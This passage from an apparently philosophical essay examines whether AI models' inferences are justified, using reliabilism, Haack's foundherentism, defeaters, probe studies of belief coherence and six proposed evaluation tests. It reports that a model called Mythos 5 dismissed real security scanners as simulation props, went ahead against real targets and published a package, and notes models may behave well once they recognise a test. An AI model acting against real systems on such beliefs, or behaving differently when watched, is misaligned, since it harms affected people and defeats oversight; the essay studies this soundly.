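By this standard, the benchmark diagnosis may well be justified. A small text-only model beat radiologists on a chest X-ray test by using clues in the questions, so answering from those clues was a reliable process there. It would probably be unreliable in a clinic, where doctors don't write questions the way benchmark authors do. Whether the diagnosis counts as justified therefore depends on how we describe the process behind it, which reliabilists call the generality problem. Smith's belief that he sees a maple tree can be described as coming from vision, from vision in good light, or from the sight of a maple on a sunny afternoon, and each of these has its own success rate. For a model in use, the sensible choice is a description that fits the setting where people will rely on it.

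BonJour's objection to reliabilism applies to the benchmark model. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he is one, who comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified despite its reliable source. The model is in a worse position than Norman, because it gives a false account of where its answers come from. Another objection to reliabilism is that if a demon fed people false perceptions, their perception would be unreliable, yet many philosophers think their beliefs would still be justified because their experiences would be just like ours. This doesn't help the model, because a model without an image doesn't have the same input as a model with one.

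Even when the model's argument is sound, a reliabilist would ignore it and ask how often the model's early choice is right. On questions about anachronisms, writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy, so whatever the models did before writing it out was almost as reliable.

Mythos 5 began by trusting its prompt, which is probably a reliable thing to do in most exercises. Its later reasoning resembles a case that reliabilists find awkward, in which Roxanne believes her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is accurate. Some philosophers reject this as a "no-lose investigation" because it could never have counted against the gauge. Mythos 5 took even signs of the real internet as features of a better simulation, so its inquiry could hardly have counted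 against its belief that it was in a simulation.

Haack (2001), in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, judges a person's evidence by how strongly it supports the claim, how well warranted the person's reasons are apart from that claim, and how much of the relevant evidence the person has. In her crossword analogy, the clues stand for experience and the entries for reasons, and only the entries need support. A weakly held reason counts for less than a firm one, like an intersecting entry written in faint pencil rather than ink.

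The model without an X-ray treated its own guess as evidence. The only real evidence it had was the wording of the question, which is evidence about how people write questions. Mythos 5's inference fails on independence. It took the security scanners for scripted characters because it already believed it was in a simulation, so they couldn't then support that belief. In the UK incident, a summary recorded the model's guess that its targets were "personas", which made the guess look settled without adding any evidence for it.

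The sound argument does well on all three counts if its premises are secure, no matter when the model wrote it. But it is unclear how far Haack's theory applies to models. She thinks seeing something supports a claim because people learn words in the presence of what the words describe. A language model learns "fracture" mostly from other words, although one trained on captioned X-rays comes closer to learning it as people do.

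The last account requires that a belief rest on good reasons and that the believer have no undefeated defeater. Goldman added a similar condition to his theory. Roughly, a belief is defeated if the believer has another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Separate instances of Mythos 5 that saw each result without the preceding story judged most of them real. If the model could have reviewed its results without that story, its belief was defeated long before it published the package.

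Goldman's formula has trouble when a defeater is itself defeated. If the lorry in the woman's street was sweeping without water, hearing only about the lorry could still have led her to give up her belief in rain. The formula therefore seems to count that belief as defeated when it no longer is, whereas Pollock's rule restores it.

| Theory | Correct diagnosis without the X-ray | Sound argument for an answer already chosen | Belief in the simulation |
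|---|---|---|---|
| Internalist coherentism | Justified, judging by one conversation | Justified | Hard to fault from inside |
| Reliabilism | Justified on the benchmark, probably not in a clinic | Justified if the early choice is reliable | Reasonable at first, unjustified later |
| Foundherentism | Unjustified as a claim about the patient | Well supported | Unjustified |
| Proper basing, no undefeated defeaters | Unjustified on the stated grounds | Not justified by that argument | Unjustified |

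The theories disagree most about the sound argument, partly because they address different questions. Someone who can check a proof only needs to know whether it is good, while a hospital buying a diagnostic system needs to know how often the system will be right at that hospital. It also matters to the hospital what the system bases its answers on, because a model that bases them on the X-ray is more likely to stay reliable when the wording of the questions changes.

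### Coherence, grounding and basing

Chacón Sartori proposes combining several of these requirements for AI. He calls a system's justification "integrated" if its reasoning is consistent, its explanations track observable causes, and its actions result from its explanations. He uses "basing" for the link from an explanation to an action, whereas epistemologists usually use it for the link from reasons to a belief.

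He tested a language model on two tasks. In one, it tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 kinds of instruction to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. In the other, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains. At each step the model had to explain why its change should work, and he checked whether the measurements changed as it had predicted.

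| Job | Change improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

If both rates cover the same steps, then between 31% and 59% of the compiler changes worked even though the explanation didn't match. In one such case, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, while the program sped up by at most 1.3%. On the training job, the explanation matched but the change failed in between 30% and 40% of steps. In one, the model correctly attributed instability to a change of training method, but its fix raised the error measure from 0.77 to 1.17.

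He attributes the contrast to how much of the relevant machinery the model can observe, and defines an "observability gap":

gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, and I(O; C) is the amount of that uncertainty the observations remove. If the causes carry four bits of uncertainty and the measurements remove one, the gap is 0.75, the fraction that remains. Compiler measurements reveal little about what happens inside a processor, whereas training measurements show directly that something is going wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the jobs also differ in difficulty and number of options, and he acknowledges that he didn't vary observability on its own.

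The experiments support his requirement of grounding better than his requirement of basing. He didn't measure coherence, because the output format forced the model to write an orderly explanation every time. He inferred from the mismatch between the two rates that basing was absent. That inference is weak for the training job, because an action based on a correct explanation can still fail. A doctor may diagnose an infection correctly, prescribe an antibiotic because of that diagnosis, and find that the bacteria are resistant. To test basing, he would have had to change the explanation and see whether the action changed.

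The proposal also doesn't require a model to respond to defeaters, although he mentions self-correction as a possible addition. A model could meet all three of his conditions when it draws a conclusion and still keep that conclusion after someone withdraws the evidence.

*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises a different worry about such tests. Research on whether a chain of thought is faithful mostly looks at inputs and outputs, but philosophers have usually held that a person infers something only if she interprets the evidence in a certain way and draws the conclusion because of that interpretation. The talk acknowledges that this view may make inference too intellectual, but argues that engineers could use the richer notion to design agents that judge their own confidence.

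Mythos 5 shows why it matters how a model interprets what it notices. It noticed the scanners and responded to them, so a test that measured only whether they affected its behaviour would have found that they did. But it mistook them for scripted characters.

Millière and Buckner cite a demanding condition from Paul Boghossian, that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. This would rule models out if they have no beliefs. Other philosophers require less, partly because animals seem to reason without thinking about whether their premises support their conclusions. Nicholas Shea, for instance, distinguishes a procedure that works the same way whatever its subject from a learned association, such as the one that completes "Curiosity killed the". Researchers can test for that difference, and some have done so with invented names.

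### Models as incoherent believers

Perhaps it makes no sense to ask whether a model's beliefs are justified, because a model has no coherent set of beliefs. This objection could mean either that models are irrational or that they are arational, a distinction Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues draw in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). A person who contradicts herself is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

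Hofweber and his co-authors think the answer depends on how developers trained the model. A false belief is defective, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by not being one. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it do that, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it produced the best predictions. So even if such a model represents the world, its representations aren't beliefs. Later training can reward truthful answers, and truth may then become the standard for the model's states. Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

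The argument depends on what the later training rewards. Human raters reward answers that seem true to them, so a false answer would earn the same reward as a true one if no rater could detect the error. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers ties the reward to correctness more directly, but only for mathematics.

If the norms do apply, one can ask how well models meet them. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 12 open models from 2024 and 2025 on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They used a probe on each model's activations to estimate the probabilities that a statement was true, false or neither. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a made-up city. Another probe did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P", where P was a statement the model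 believed and x was one it didn't disbelieve.

In the logic they use, "Given x, P" has the same value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither. Writing T, F and N for the three probabilities, the estimates for a pair are coherent only if all of these hold:

- T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)
- F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)
- F(x) ≤ N(given x, P)
- N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

If x is false, the conditional is neither true nor false. Otherwise, it is true if P is true, false if P is false, and neither if P is neither.

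The wet street meets these conditions. Let x be "the street is wet" and P "it rained". Out of 100 nights, it rains and the street is wet on 16, the street is wet without rain on 8, and the street is dry on 76. The conditional is therefore true with probability 0.16, false with probability 0.08 and neither with probability 0.76. Dividing 0.16 by 0.16 + 0.08 gives two thirds, the probability of rain given a wet street.

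The conditions are very tight for the pairs in the study. Together they limit each of the conditional's probabilities to a range no wider than F(x). If a model gives "Paris is in France" a 1% chance of being false, its probabilities for "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway" must be within one percentage point of those for "Oslo is in Norway", and may differ only in the permitted direction.

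No model passed on more than 0.206% of pairs in any subject, and some passed on none. But separate probes made the estimates, and the test tolerated violations of only one hundred-millionth, so a little measurement noise would make almost any pair fail. The researchers also calculated the smallest adjustment that would make each pair coherent, and it was usually modest. For the typical model, the median adjustment per probability was about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

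Even this is only a partial test, because every pair could be coherent while the whole set was impossible. The probes also show what can be read from the activations, which the model may not use. Millière and Buckner describe truth probes that did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on, apparently because they had learned to detect something other than truth.

Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in a belief's stability, which they scored as the share of other statements x for which the conditional's probability of truth stayed above a threshold. They then matched beliefs that the models held equally strongly and challenged each one with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clear in only 11 of those, and one combination clearly showed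 the opposite.

The remarks gave no reason to change an answer, and most of the statements x had little bearing on P. A high score therefore suggests that a model keeps its answer when it should, which is half of defeater-sensitivity. It doesn't show that the model would change its answer when given a good reason to, or that the answer is true, since false beliefs can also be very stable.

So the objection is partly right. A model may not have a single coherent view of the world, but its conclusions can still depend on evidence. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about wildlife even though the snow has no knowledge. Likewise, a user who relies on a model's diagnosis needs it to depend on the X-ray, whether or not the model believes the diagnosis. An agent that acts on its conclusions must also respond to defeaters, which tracks in the snow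 can't do.

### Tests for a justified inference

The experiments in the seven cases suggest a practical standard that doesn't require settling what models believe. People should rely on a model's conclusion to the extent that it changes with the relevant evidence, stays the same when only irrelevant things change, and does better than rival conclusions when tested against worked-out predictions. Six tests help assess this, but a model can pass any one of them without its inference being justified.

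The easiest test is to remove the evidence. If a model gives a diagnosis with the X-ray and declines without it, the diagnosis depends on having an image, though perhaps not on what the image shows. A model that had only learned to decline when shown a black rectangle would pass this test but still fail when given the wrong image.

Editing the evidence is a more demanding test. A tester can swap in another patient's X-ray that calls for a different diagnosis. If the answer changes to match, it depends on the image's content, though perhaps on the wrong part of it. A model might rely on a label that the emergency ward puts in the corner of its scans, and do well because emergency patients have more fractures. Covering the label would expose this, but the tester would have to think of doing so.

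Testers can also edit a model's written reasons to see whether its answer depends on them, or edit its stated conclusion to see whether its action depends on that. A change in what the model writes isn't enough to show a change in what it does. When there were more signs that its target was real, Mythos 5 voiced more doubts but went ahead as often as before.

A tester can check whether a model can undo a conclusion by withdrawing a premise after the model answers. The test needs cases where the answer should change and cases where it shouldn't. Success on both shows that the model can work out what the remaining evidence supports, at least in that kind of problem. But the model may have learned only the format, since training on one kind of puzzle helped little with another.

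A tester can check whether a model's earlier commitments distorted its reading of a piece of evidence by showing that evidence alone to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy agrees with the original, the history probably did little harm. If it disagrees, the history didn't necessarily distort the original's reading, because it may contain relevant information, such as a prompt that says there is no internet access. Even when the two agree, both may be wrong, because they share the same training. For example, both might mistake a programmer's ordinary instruction file for planted bait.

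Before a result comes in, someone can ask the model what each rival explanation predicts. Correct predictions show that it could recognise contrary evidence, but not that the true explanation is on the list, and a model could pass by listing only weak rivals. It could also predict correctly and then ignore the result, as many models did when they recognised that an update weakened a hypothesis but still kept their answer.

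When several answers or sources agree, the tester should check their independence by counting how often they make the same mistake on questions with known answers. If their errors coincide no more often than by chance, agreement on a new question can count as extra evidence. But independent answers or sources can still be inaccurate, as the random guessers showed. Two models might also make different mistakes on the test questions and still share a misconception about the new one.

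Passing a test is stronger evidence that an inference is justified when unjustified inferences rarely pass. Suppose that 95% of well-grounded diagnoses pass the removal test, but so do 60% of ungrounded ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is weak evidence. If 90% of well-grounded diagnoses and 10% of ungrounded ones pass the swap test, the ratio for that test is 9. Passing both would give a ratio of about 14 if the results were independent given how well grounded the diagnosis was.

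The six results often won't be independent, because a model that recognises a test may behave well on all six, and each further pass then adds little evidence. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying transcripts from ordinary use and changing one thing at a time, as Anthropic did with the record of Mythos 5's run. A replay can still look artificial to the model, so testers should also check whether its reasoning mentions a test, though a model may suspect one without writing it down.
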